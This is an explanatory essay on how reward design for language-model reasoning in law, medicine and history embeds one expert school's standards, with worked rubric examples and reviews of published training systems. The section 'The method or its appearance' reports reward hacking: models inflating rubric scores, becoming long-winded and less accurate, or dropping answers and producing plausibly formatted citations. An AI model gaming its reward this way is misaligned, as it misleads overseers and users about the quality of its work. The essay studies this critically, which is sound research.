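# Whose reasoning to reward when experts follow rival schools

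## What is rewarded when an AI is trained on its reasoning?

A language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of existing writing. Most then train it further by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a person or a program scores the answer, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A computer can score answers in mathematics and programming, but often not in law, medicine and history, where qualified people disagree about what good reasoning is. Anyone who wants to reward a model for reasoning well about a statute or a diagnosis therefore has to choose, knowingly or not, whose standard of good reasoning to use.

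*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the arithmetic of group relative policy optimization, a common training method. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The model becomes more likely to produce answers with a positive result and less likely to produce those with a negative one. The procedure is the same whether the rewards come from an exact check against a known solution or from a law professor with strong views.

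A model's answer usually comes with a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to it. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the reasoning, judged either step by step or against criteria. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes the two by timing. It describes an outcome reward as zero until the response ends, when the model receives a single number, and a step-level reward as a number given at the end of each step.

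### Mathematics, where a step can be checked

The early comparisons of the two rewards used mathematics problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used grade-school problems with whole-number answers. They trained one model only on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate worked human solutions. The outcome-trained model got 23.5% of final answers wrong, nearly the same as the imitation-trained model's 22.3%. But among problems with correct final answers, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's traces contained a mistake, compared with 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's, though the raters disagreed enough to make both figures rough. In one problem about face masks, the outcome-trained model reached the correct answer, 12, after stating that there are two days in a day.

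A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to competition mathematics and collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They used these labels to train a reward model, a model that learns to predict human judges' scores so that it can score another model's output in their place. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies those probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with four steps at 0.95 each scores 0.81, but if one of those steps is at 0.10 instead, the score is 0.09. Lightman and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of many sampled solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained reward model's picks were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for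 a reward model trained on final answers.

These results depend on agreed standards for checking each step, which mathematics has and most other fields lack. To prove that A implies (B implies A), one assumes A, assumes B, repeats A, and closes the assumptions. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) prints this proof with a justification beside each line. A reader who finds the proof ugly must still accept every line or point to the one that breaks a rule. Ordinary school problems are less formal, but they have known solutions. Uesato and colleagues relied on this when they defined a major mistake for their raters as a false statement, or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second half of that definition can't be applied where nobody agrees on the correct solution. Even in mathematics, the labels depended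 a little on taste. Lightman and colleagues required a step to be reasonable as well as correct to get a positive label, and used a neutral label for steps that were valid but unhelpful.

It is still uncertain how widely process supervision applies. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes research on step scoring as still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is right. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) lists medicine and law among the fields to which process supervision might or might not carry over. Some evidence suggests that it can, with the right training data. *VersaPRM* (2025) presents a step-scoring model trained on data from many subjects. It reports that the model improved on simple majority voting by 7.9% on the law questions of a standard test, compared with 1.3% for a step scorer built for mathematics. But those questions are multiple-choice with an answer key, so the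 result doesn't show whether the model would help with questions on which lawyers disagree.

### Step scores and rubrics

Process reward takes two main forms. The older is a reward model that scores each step by predicting how its human labellers would have judged it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts such a learned judge with a programmatic check, which applies a fixed test instead of making a prediction. A reward model's scores therefore depend heavily on the labellers' instructions. In *VersaPRM*, a step earns the top label only if its content is accurate and agrees with "known principles" or with the problem as given. That phrase is harmless in algebra, but in statutory interpretation experts disagree about what the known principles are.

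The other form is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria against which a judge marks an answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics for the final response from rubrics for the intermediate steps; only criteria about the reasoning make a process reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the marks into a reward with this formula:

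$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ is the model's response, and $k$ is the number of criteria in the rubric. The weight $w_j$ is the importance of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,\hat{y})$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward $r$ is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so with positive weights it runs from 0 to 1. If the rubric's only criterion is a match with the known correct answer, the formula gives an ordinary outcome reward.

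Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. The model marked each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then applied the criteria in place of a human expert. The method worked best when this judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. On HealthBench, a test built on physicians' own rubrics, this version beat training on a mark out of ten given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. Judging each criterion separately and taking a weighted sum is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). Anyone can follow the arithmetic of a weighted sum, which is an advantage.

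### What makes a school

Here, a school is a group of qualified experts who share standards for what counts as evidence and as a valid step in reasoning, and whose standards differ from those of other qualified experts. Experts can disagree about a conclusion without belonging to different schools, as when two doctors weigh the same test results by the same standards and reach different diagnoses. Doctors disagree about method if one thinks a patient's own account can outweigh a clinical trial and the other does not, even if they prescribe the same drug.

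In American law, for example, the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) names two main theories of how judges should read statutes. Textualists think judges should confine themselves primarily to the text, while purposivists think judges should prefer the reading that advances the statute's purpose. Both camps see themselves as faithful to the legislature. Their standard test case is a rule that reads, in full, "no vehicles in the park".

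The example comes from a 1958 exchange between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller, which Schauer (2008) reconstructs in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Hart thought that such a rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, and a fringe of doubtful ones. Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in everyday speech, but Fuller denied that anyone could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for.

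A textualist and a purposivist would both bar a family minivan out for a drive, but for different reasons. Two purposivists share a method but can still disagree about a silent electric cart, if one thinks the rule is for safety and the other thinks it is for quiet.

### The ambulance under two rubrics

Suppose now that someone collapses in the park and an ambulance arrives at the gate. A model must say whether the rule lets it in, and writes this trace:

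1. The rule is "no vehicles in the park".
2. In ordinary speech a vehicle is a machine that carries people or goods, so an ambulance is a vehicle.
3. The aim of the rule is to keep people in the park safe.
4. An ambulance on its way to an injured person serves that aim.
5. Therefore the ambulance may enter.

The aim in step 3 comes from *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020), which gives it when describing Fuller's side of the debate. The two rubrics below are invented for illustration, but their weights for essential, important and optional criteria come from Gunjal and colleagues.

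| School | Criterion | Weight | Does the trace meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textualist | The conclusion rests on the ordinary meaning of the words, not on an unstated aim | 1.0 | No |
| Textualist | The trace gives the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" and applies it to the ambulance | 0.7 | Yes |
| Textualist | The trace looks for a definition or an exception elsewhere in the park's rules | 0.3 | No |
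| Purposivist | The trace identifies the aim of the rule | 1.0 | Yes |
| Purposivist | The trace tests the ambulance against that aim and concludes accordingly | 0.7 | Yes |
| Purposivist | The trace offers evidence for the aim, such as the council's debates | 0.3 | No |

Each rubric has a total weight of 2.0, so the same five sentences earn a reward of 0.7 / 2.0 = 0.35 under the textualist rubric and 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 under the purposivist one. The gap is half the scale, though no fact is in dispute. The textualist score is arguably too generous, since the trace fails the one criterion that defines a textualist. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it compensation when a response scored by a weighted sum makes up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

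Adding a second trace shows how the gap affects training. In this trace, the model gives the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", finds no exception for emergencies in the park's rules, and concludes that the ambulance must stay out. The textualist rubric gives it 1.00 and the purposivist rubric gives it 0. If these two traces form the whole group, the subtraction and division described earlier yield −1 for the first trace and +1 for the second under the textualist rubric. Under the purposivist rubric the signs swap, so the two rubrics push the model in opposite directions. They push with equal force because dividing by the standard deviation gives values of the same size however far apart the two traces' scores are.

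### Where a school enters the reward

A school's views can affect the reward in three places: the list of steps a good trace must contain, the wording and weight of the criteria, and the judge who applies them.

The steps in a rubric are listed before they are weighted. If the rubric requires a statement of the rule's aim, a strict textualist cannot get a perfect score, whatever the weights. Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that even splitting a trace into steps is a decision. That decision need not be deliberate. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the criteria came from reference answers, and rubrics written without them trained a worse model (32.0% on HealthBench, against 35.9%). This is a good reason to use reference answers, but it also means that the steps a reference author thought necessary can become the steps that earn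 reward, even though nobody in the experiment set out to favour a school.

Weights matter for law because the two theories overlap so much. The Congressional Research Service counts five kinds of interpretive tool, from ordinary meaning to legislative history, and finds that judges who hold either theory may use all five. A judge's theory affects the order of the tools and how much each one counts. Suppose a rubric has only two criteria, that the conclusion follows from the ordinary meaning and that it serves the law's aim. The first ambulance trace meets only the aim criterion. It scores 0.23 with weights of 1.0 for meaning and 0.3 for aim, and 0.77 with the weights swapped. Either version could truthfully be described as covering text and purpose. The written weights may also differ from the effective ones. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* shows that when a grader gives graded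 scores, criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally, because the grader separates good from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. Shan and Shao warn that weighting choices can conceal whose values dominate.

The reward also depends on how the judge reads the rubric. A third trace might concede that an ambulance is a vehicle but let it in, arguing that nobody who heard "no vehicles in the park" would ordinarily take the words to cover an ambulance on an emergency call. It is unclear whether that counts as textualism. Verdict's *A Supreme Court Admiralty Case Sheds Light on a Longstanding Debate* (2012) assumes that it does not, and says modern textualists such as Justice Antonin Scalia would keep the ambulance out because it is a vehicle in the common meaning of the term. Yet *Textualism's Defining Moment* quotes Frank Easterbrook, a leading textualist, locating a statute's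 meaning in the understanding of an objectively reasonable person, and a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy raises the possibility that ordinary principles of conversation already exempt the ambulance. Using the same textualist rubric, a judge who follows Verdict would give the third trace 0.35, while one who accepts the conversational reading would give it 0.85. That gap is as large as the one between the two schools.

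When a language model is the judge, the choice of model affects the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave several models the same medical rubrics and responses and compared their verdicts with the majority of a three-model panel. Agreement ranged from 61.9% for the weakest judge to 92.6% for the strongest; GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, reached 82.9%. Most of the disagreement probably comes from carelessness rather than allegiance to a school, since the weakest judge erred almost entirely by giving credit that the panel refused. In law, *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models' judgments of ordinary meaning correlate to some degree with people's, but that the models sometimes give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. A criterion that rewards textualist reasoning therefore depends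 on how accurately the judge identifies ordinary meaning.

### Rewarding only the answer

Outcome reward, which scores only the conclusion and lets the model reason as it likes, still requires a choice between the schools. For the ambulance, someone has to write either "may enter" or "must stay out" in the answer key. That choice is harder to see there because the key contains no reasons. Taking the answer from a court ruling does not help much, since the judges had a method too.

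An outcome reward is also a much weaker check on reasoning here than it is in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues found that reward models trained only on final answers ended up agreeing more with the labels on steps than with the final-answer labels used to train them. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, and expected the two kinds of feedback to diverge elsewhere. For example, if the answer key for the park case is "may enter", the purposivist and conversational traces both get full marks, although the purposivist rubric would give the conversational trace nothing because it never mentions an aim. A guess with no reasoning would also get full marks half the time.

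Some disputes have outcomes that can settle them, such as whether a patient recovers. Where there is no such outcome and no agreed answer, scoring only the conclusion still favours one school, and it rewards the model for reaching that school's answer even by reasoning that neither school would accept.

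## Where have existing training systems already chosen a method?

Several published systems train or guide models to reason about law or medicine by one particular method. Some developers compared their method with a rival and explained why they preferred it. Others describe their method as the normal one in the profession. The most explicit choice comes from Chinese criminal law, where scholars have argued for years over two theories of what makes an act a crime.

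### Two theories of crime

Chinese lawyers took the four-element theory from Soviet law in the 1950s. Under it, an act is a crime only if all four elements are present. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the elements for theft. The subject is a person old enough to be criminally responsible, which for theft means 16. The object is what the law protects, here public or private property. The conduct is stealing a large amount, or stealing repeatedly. The mental state is intent, with the purpose of illegal possession.

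The three-tier theory, which reached China from German and Japanese law, consists of three questions answered in a fixed order: whether the conduct fits the statute's description of the offence, whether it was unlawful or justified, and whether the person can be blamed for it. A finding in the defendant's favour at any tier ends the inquiry.

Suppose a man with a knife attacks someone in the street. The victim pushes him away, and he falls and breaks a leg. The possible charge is intentional injury. All four elements of the four-element theory seem to be present: the victim is an adult, the law protects the attacker's bodily health, the push injured him, and the push was deliberate. Yet Chinese law does not treat reasonable self-defence as a crime. Textbooks on the four-element theory usually deal with self-defence separately, under acts that look like crimes but do no harm to society. Supporters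 of the theory reply that such an act never truly had all four elements, because a harmless act cannot satisfy them. The three-tier theory considers self-defence in its second tier. The push fits the description of injuring someone, so the inquiry moves to that tier, where self-defence justifies the push and there is no need to ask whether the victim was to blame.

A court would acquit under either theory here, but the theories can lead to different results when several people are involved. If a fifteen-year-old steals while an adult keeps watch, a lawyer using the three-tier theory can say that the theft was unlawful even though the child is not to blame, and that the adult is liable for assisting it. Under the four-element theory, the theft is not a crime because the child is too young to be a qualified subject, so it is harder to explain what crime the adult assisted.

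### Three reasons for four elements

In *JUREX-4E*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose the four-element theory and explained their choice. Experts who had passed China's national legal qualification exam spent seven months writing out the four elements of 155 criminal charges. The result is a knowledge base, reference text that a model can read while it works, rather than a reward. Liu and colleagues used it to help models tell similar charges apart and find similar cases. The standards for the legal rewards described below come from other sources.

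Liu and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring four elements to three tiers. The first is that the four-element theory dominates Chinese judicial practice. An and colleagues, relying on a 2011 legal work, also report that nearly all Chinese criminal judges use it to justify their decisions, though the two papers share two authors. The theory's dominance is a good reason to choose it if the aim is to predict or imitate Chinese courts, but it has no bearing on which theory leads to better reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the debate continues.

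The second reason is that the four-element theory separates objective conduct from subjective intent, which gives a model clear points to check. This has some merit, since versions of the three-tier theory differ on whether intent belongs in the first tier or the third. But the three-tier theory also provides clear points to check, because its three questions come in a fixed order, and the second, on justification, has no counterpart among the four elements.

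The third reason is the weakest. Liu and colleagues argue that the annotations can be adapted to the three-tier theory by considering the objective elements before the subjective ones, but reordering the elements does not add the missing question of whether the act was justified. In the knife case, a model could consider the four elements in any order and all of them would still appear to be present.

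If a developer turned the four elements into a rubric of four equally weighted criteria, the choice of theory would affect the reward. A three-tier trace of the knife case stops at the second tier, so it would cover the protected interest, the push and, in most modern versions, the intent, but not the defender's age, which belongs to the third tier. It would earn 0.75 even though it reached the correct acquittal by a respectable method.

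The tests in *JUREX-4E* don't settle which theory is better for a model either, because they didn't compare the experts' four elements with a three-tier version. Expert writing did help a little. Given only the facts, GPT-4o picked the right charge from a pair of similar ones in 88.72% of cases. This rose to 92.09% with the text of the statutes, 92.40% with four elements written by a language model, and 93.05% with the experts' version.

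The annotators also had to follow a method for reading statutes, starting from the literal meaning of the article and turning to other methods, such as asking about purpose, only where the words left the matter open. That order would suit a textualist better than a purposivist. But the annotators did record some disagreements. For robbery, they included both the main view, that violence must be severe enough to endanger the victim's life or health, and some scholars' view that any force against the body is enough. A marker in the text shows where the two views conflict. A single-number reward has no obvious place for such a marker.

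### The syllogism as a reward

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, put a form of reasoning directly into the reward. Their model answers multiple-choice questions, mostly from a public collection of Chinese legal questions. Its total reward is a weighted sum of three scores:

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{legal}}$$

The accuracy score is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1 if the response puts its reasoning and answer in the required places. Another language model reads the reasoning and gives the third score, for legal validity, which is 0, 1 or 2. It is instructed to look for formal citations and for principles such as the syllogism, in which a conclusion follows from a general legal rule and a specific fact.

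A perfect response scores 1.2, with at most 0.2 of that coming from legal validity. A right answer with worthless reasoning still scores 1.0, while a wrong answer scores at most 0.3, however good its reasoning is. The validity score also depends on how closely the reasoning matches the expected answer, so it is partly an outcome reward.

The syllogism had more influence on the earlier stage of training, when the model imitated worked examples. The team had a language model rewrite a sample of the examples and score all of them for sound legal reasoning. Where a question had several valid lines of reasoning, the team preferred those closer to "recognized legal standards and practices". If those lines came from different schools, the language model used the team's instructions to decide which school's practices counted as recognized.

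*Unilaw-R1* justifies using the syllogism by noting that it is common in legal analysis. The syllogism fits less well with reasoning by analogy, in which a lawyer compares the new case with earlier ones and may never state a general rule. It also doesn't settle the dispute between textualists and purposivists, because both can write syllogisms. The textualist's first premise about the park is that no vehicle may enter, and the purposivist's is that no vehicle may enter if it endangers the people there. The rest follows in each case, so they disagree only about the first premise.

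### Four steps to a sentence

In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further and fixed the order of the steps. Given the facts of a Chinese criminal case, their model extracts the key facts, finds the statute, determines the charge and predicts the sentence. They took these four steps from the workflow of Chinese criminal courts. A larger language model wrote the worked examples for the first stage of training. It was given each court's judgment and asked to explain how to reach it from the facts.

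In the second stage, three-quarters of the reward depends mainly on matching the court's statutes, charge and sentence. One-sixteenth depends on whether all four steps are present and long enough. The remaining three-sixteenths is for consistency, which is scored in three parts. The first uses a simple statistical model to estimate how well the facts support the chosen statute. The second uses a table built from past cases to score how closely the statute and the charge are connected. The third compares the predicted sentence with the usual range for that charge and is highest near the average. The consistency score therefore favours typical decisions. A judge who gave an unusually light sentence for good reasons would score badly on the third part.

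*JPO* includes a real case much like the one with the knife. A man argued with his neighbour over drainage pipes and pushed him, and the neighbour broke a leg. The court imposed 12 months for intentional injury, and the worked trace reached 10 months. If the neighbour had attacked him with a knife, the right answer might have been no charge and no sentence. The reward formulas give zero for the charge when a model names none, and zero for two of the three parts of consistency, so a model that correctly accepted self-defence would lose most of the reward.

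This gap probably made little difference in the experiments. Kang and colleagues left out documents that lacked a charge or a sentence, so their training cases would have included few or no acquittals. But leaving those documents out also gave the model almost no chance to learn when a defence succeeds, the question on which the two theories of crime differ most in their reasoning.

Kang and colleagues compared their four-step structure with three alternatives by repeating the training with free-form reasoning, a three-step scheme of facts, elements and charge, and a tree of legal issues, adapting the reward each time. They scored each predicted sentence on a scale where 1 is an exact match with the court's and the score falls quickly as the error grows. The four-step version scored 0.551, the issue tree 0.525, the three-step scheme 0.517 and free-form reasoning 0.503. The four-step version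 also did best on statutes and charges, by smaller margins. The researchers do not claim that their structure is best for every task, and they say that their scores do not fully capture why particular facts satisfy the elements of a statute. The test measured agreement with courts, so it shows which of these structures best helps a model predict Chinese judgments. A structure could do that well and still omit reasoning that many criminal lawyers would consider necessary.

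### Order, completeness, correctness and repetition

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that leaves more room for different methods. One of its three dimensions, Chain, scores the reasoning that connects a case to its conclusion: whether the steps come in a logical order, whether any are missing, whether each serves its proper function, and whether they repeat or contradict each other. Legal experts helped write these criteria. They started from their own idea of a good legal answer, then compared models' responses with reference answers to see what had gone wrong.

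Lawyers of any school could accept the four criteria as stated. As in the park rubrics, the list of steps sets the method. If a task prescribes its steps, a program checks the response against the list. Otherwise, a language model judges the order and completeness of the reasoning based on what the question requires.

The measured benefit of Chain is small. On Chinese tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence, a model trained only to imitate good answers scored 55.99 out of 100. Further training on the Chain reward raised this to 56.40, while further training on the final answer alone lowered it to 55.29. Chain training did not restore the model's score for citing the right legal basis, which was 39.55 afterwards, compared with 42.10 for the original model before any of this training.

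### Medicine by committee

In medicine, the standard usually comes from a group of doctors instead of a named theory. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. Hundreds of physicians annotated about 5,000 health conversations with more than 48,000 conversation-specific criteria (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A smaller version, HealthBench Consensus, keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed were suitable, which can exclude criteria that matter to a minority of doctors. Physicians also sometimes disagree about whether an answer meets a written criterion.

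Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Google, thought this approach too expensive to repeat for every new system. Their alternative, RubricsTree, has just over 100 yes-or-no criteria that apply to many conversations. A panel led by an experienced physician reviewed 4,000 real questions from users of a health assistant and agreed on the criteria together, using medical literature and their own experience. A language model picks the relevant criteria for each new question. Training Qwen models with RubricsTree as the reward improved their HealthBench scores by up to 66.7% in relative terms.

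The criteria form a tree, and each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it. Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to avoid bias, since the panel did not set the weights by hand. But a criterion's weight then depends heavily on how the criteria are grouped. If a tree has two main branches, one with two criteria and the other with ten, each criterion in the first has a weight of 0.25 and each in the second has 0.05. Doctors who gave patient communication its own main branch would give it more weight, whether or not they meant to.

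A separate panel of six experts agreed closely with RubricsTree's scores. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, RubricsTree reached 0.787, against 0.431 for an earlier automatic method. But the criteria had been developed to leave as little as possible that a yes-or-no check could not settle. A doctor who thinks good practice often means weighing a patient's own account against the published evidence would find parts of that judgment hard to put into such a list. The high agreement is therefore evidence that the criteria are clear, but weaker evidence that they cover everything on which good doctors differ.

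### History, without a reward

The most careful attempt to write down historians' standards has so far not been used as a reward. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProHist-Bench, a test about the imperial examinations that selected China's officials for some 1,300 years. It has 400 questions and 10,891 criteria.

Six historians wrote the questions, reference answers and criteria. At least one other historian reviewed each question, and a third, senior historian settled any disagreement. Two senior historians then checked everything, and a majority vote decided any remaining disputes. Finally, the team checked a random 5% in depth, and a single error meant rechecking the whole set. The historians also revised many of the criteria after seeing what models wrote, because the first versions were sometimes too coarse.

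The answers follow the mainstream view and list the alternatives where an issue is unsettled. But the team discarded questions that were "overly subjective" or so contested that they could not write stable criteria. This is sensible for a test, which needs to give consistent results, but it also removes the questions on which schools of history would differ most. About 59% of the remaining criteria concern organizing facts, 6.7% reasoning from evidence, and 0.9% bringing different scholarly viewpoints together. Each criterion for the harder skills carries more weight, which offsets some of this imbalance, but a developer who used these criteria as a reward would still mostly be rewarding well-organized facts.

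Experts can accept a criterion when they review it and still apply it differently. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a similar test for law and finance, 182 professionals wrote questions and criteria, and independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. The instructions had asked for criteria that would let most readers agree on whether an answer met them. But when two experts used the criteria to grade the same answers, their agreement was only 0.589 on the scale used for RubricsTree.

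### The method or its appearance

A reward for a method is useful only if the model learns the method, and right answers are poor evidence that it has. An and colleagues tested five models that predicted criminal charges with 82% to 91% accuracy. They removed from each case every sentence about one of the four elements of a crime, so that the remaining facts no longer proved one. Most of the models still failed to treat the defendant as innocent, because they had learned to predict courts' decisions without learning the theory courts use to reach them.

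Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried the opposite extreme and rewarded a model only for the look of legal writing, measured by the number of citations, the number of legal terms, and the length of each response. The reward did not depend on whether the response gave the right answer, or any answer. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, accuracy fell from 0.500, which is what guessing would give, to 0.072. Most of the fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses that ended with an answer in the required form dropped from 90% to 10.9%.

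A length limit partly explains this. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, the small pieces in which a model writes text, but the reward kept rising for responses longer than that. The model wrote until it ran out of room, and the answer, which had to come last, was often cut off. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing itself. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but on only about 35 questions, and in a smaller test it got one of five right. The citations improved only in appearance. Every case name Sahoo and Shenk extracted after training passed a check of its form, but that check cannot show whether the case exists.

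None of the legal rewards described above is as crude as this. In *Unilaw-R1* and *JPO*, most of the reward depends on the right result, so a model that stopped answering would lose most of it. *LexReward* has a style dimension, but it scores how closely a response resembles real judgments in features such as sentence length and legal vocabulary. For vocabulary, it compares the proportions of different legal terms with those in real judgments, so using more legal terms doesn't by itself raise the score. The danger for these systems is subtler, because a trace can contain every required step without those steps helping to produce the answer.

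Mahmoud and colleagues found something close to this with rubrics in medicine and science. They trained models against a weak judge and a strong one, and had their three-model panel check the results. With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. Early in the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the judge had newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65%. The judge's typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a point that the response only implied. With the strong judge, the rejection rate in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%.

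The problem remained even with the strong judge. The evaluating models preferred the trained model's responses when they could see the rubric, but the original model's when they could not. Training had made responses more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. The rubrics mostly checked whether something was present, and the model learned to include it. A rubric for a school of legal reasoning would probably have the same problem, since requirements to state the law's purpose or give a word's ordinary meaning also check whether something is present.

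In a more encouraging test from *JPO*, lawyers working with Kang and colleagues changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The fully trained model changed its statute, charge or sentence in the right direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% for a model trained only to imitate worked examples and 43% for the original. The fully trained model's figure fell to 60% when the larger model that wrote the examples was allowed to work backwards from the verdict. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. The test does show that the model responds to legally important facts, but the lawyers didn't change the reasoning, so a model whose predictions didn't depend on its four written steps could also have passed.

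## Do doctors disagree by school or case by case?

A developer who wants to reward good medical reasoning needs to know whether doctors disagree by school or case by case. If they follow different schools, each with its own standard, the developer can at least name the schools and choose among them. But choosing a school would settle very little if doctors who share every principle still disagree about particular patients. Two studies from 2026 point in opposite directions. In one, three psychiatrists rated the same AI replies, and the researchers traced the psychiatrists' disagreements to three incompatible clinical philosophies. The other analysed judgments by 186 physicians and found that a physician's general leniency explained almost nothing.

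### How much doctors disagree anyway

In a large American study, 115 pathologists examined biopsies from 240 breast lesions. Their overall agreement was 75.3%, according to the evidence review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*. *Progress in Medicine* (2015) reports that agreement in the same study was 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

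A percentage like this can flatter the raters. Two doctors who each pass 90% of answers at random, without reading them, will agree 82% of the time. Measures of inter-rater reliability correct for this. The best known is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative when raters agree less often than chance would predict.

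In field trials for DSM-5, the current American manual of mental disorders, psychiatrists used kappa to measure how well clinicians agreed when they separately assessed the same patients. *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual, gives kappas of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports a kappa of only 0.28 for major depression. The clinicians all used the same written criteria, so doctors can disagree this much without following rival schools.

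Doctors sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists reread breast slides they had diagnosed months earlier. They repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and 53% for atypia. For atypia, they agreed with their own earlier diagnoses about as rarely as pathologists agreed with other people's, although the two figures come from different comparisons.

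### Three psychiatrists, three frameworks

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked whether experts agree well enough for AI developers to train on their ratings. They wrote messages from imaginary people with conditions ranging from attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to psychosis, and four language models produced 360 replies. After a 90-minute calibration session on the rubric, three psychiatrists each scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm. One factor, boundaries and ethical disclaimers, covered how clearly a reply explained the AI's limits and advised professional help.

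The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variation between replies that the raters agree about, divided by the total variation, which also includes differences in how strict the raters are and everything left over. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. For all eight factors together it was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in scores came from the replies.

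Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of raters' disagreement about the same reply to the disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. For boundaries, alpha was −0.203, which means raters disagreed more than would be expected by chance.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some topics than on others. Their scores were on average 0.598 points from the mean of the three for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 points for replies about ADHD. The difference of 0.137 points is small on a five-point scale but unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). It is surprising because guidance on safe replies is clearer for suicide than for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists differ in how much risk they tolerate and in how directive they think an AI should be. They describe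 suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics, but in their results the average distance was slightly larger, at 0.602 points, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A put safety first and checked whether each reply could hurt someone. Replies that avoided harm generally passed, and A gave the highest scores, averaging 4.19. B cared most about whether a reply would keep people talking and lead them to seek help, and worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". B's scores averaged 3.76. C stressed culture and circumstances, which an AI usually has no information about, and gave scores averaging 3.64.

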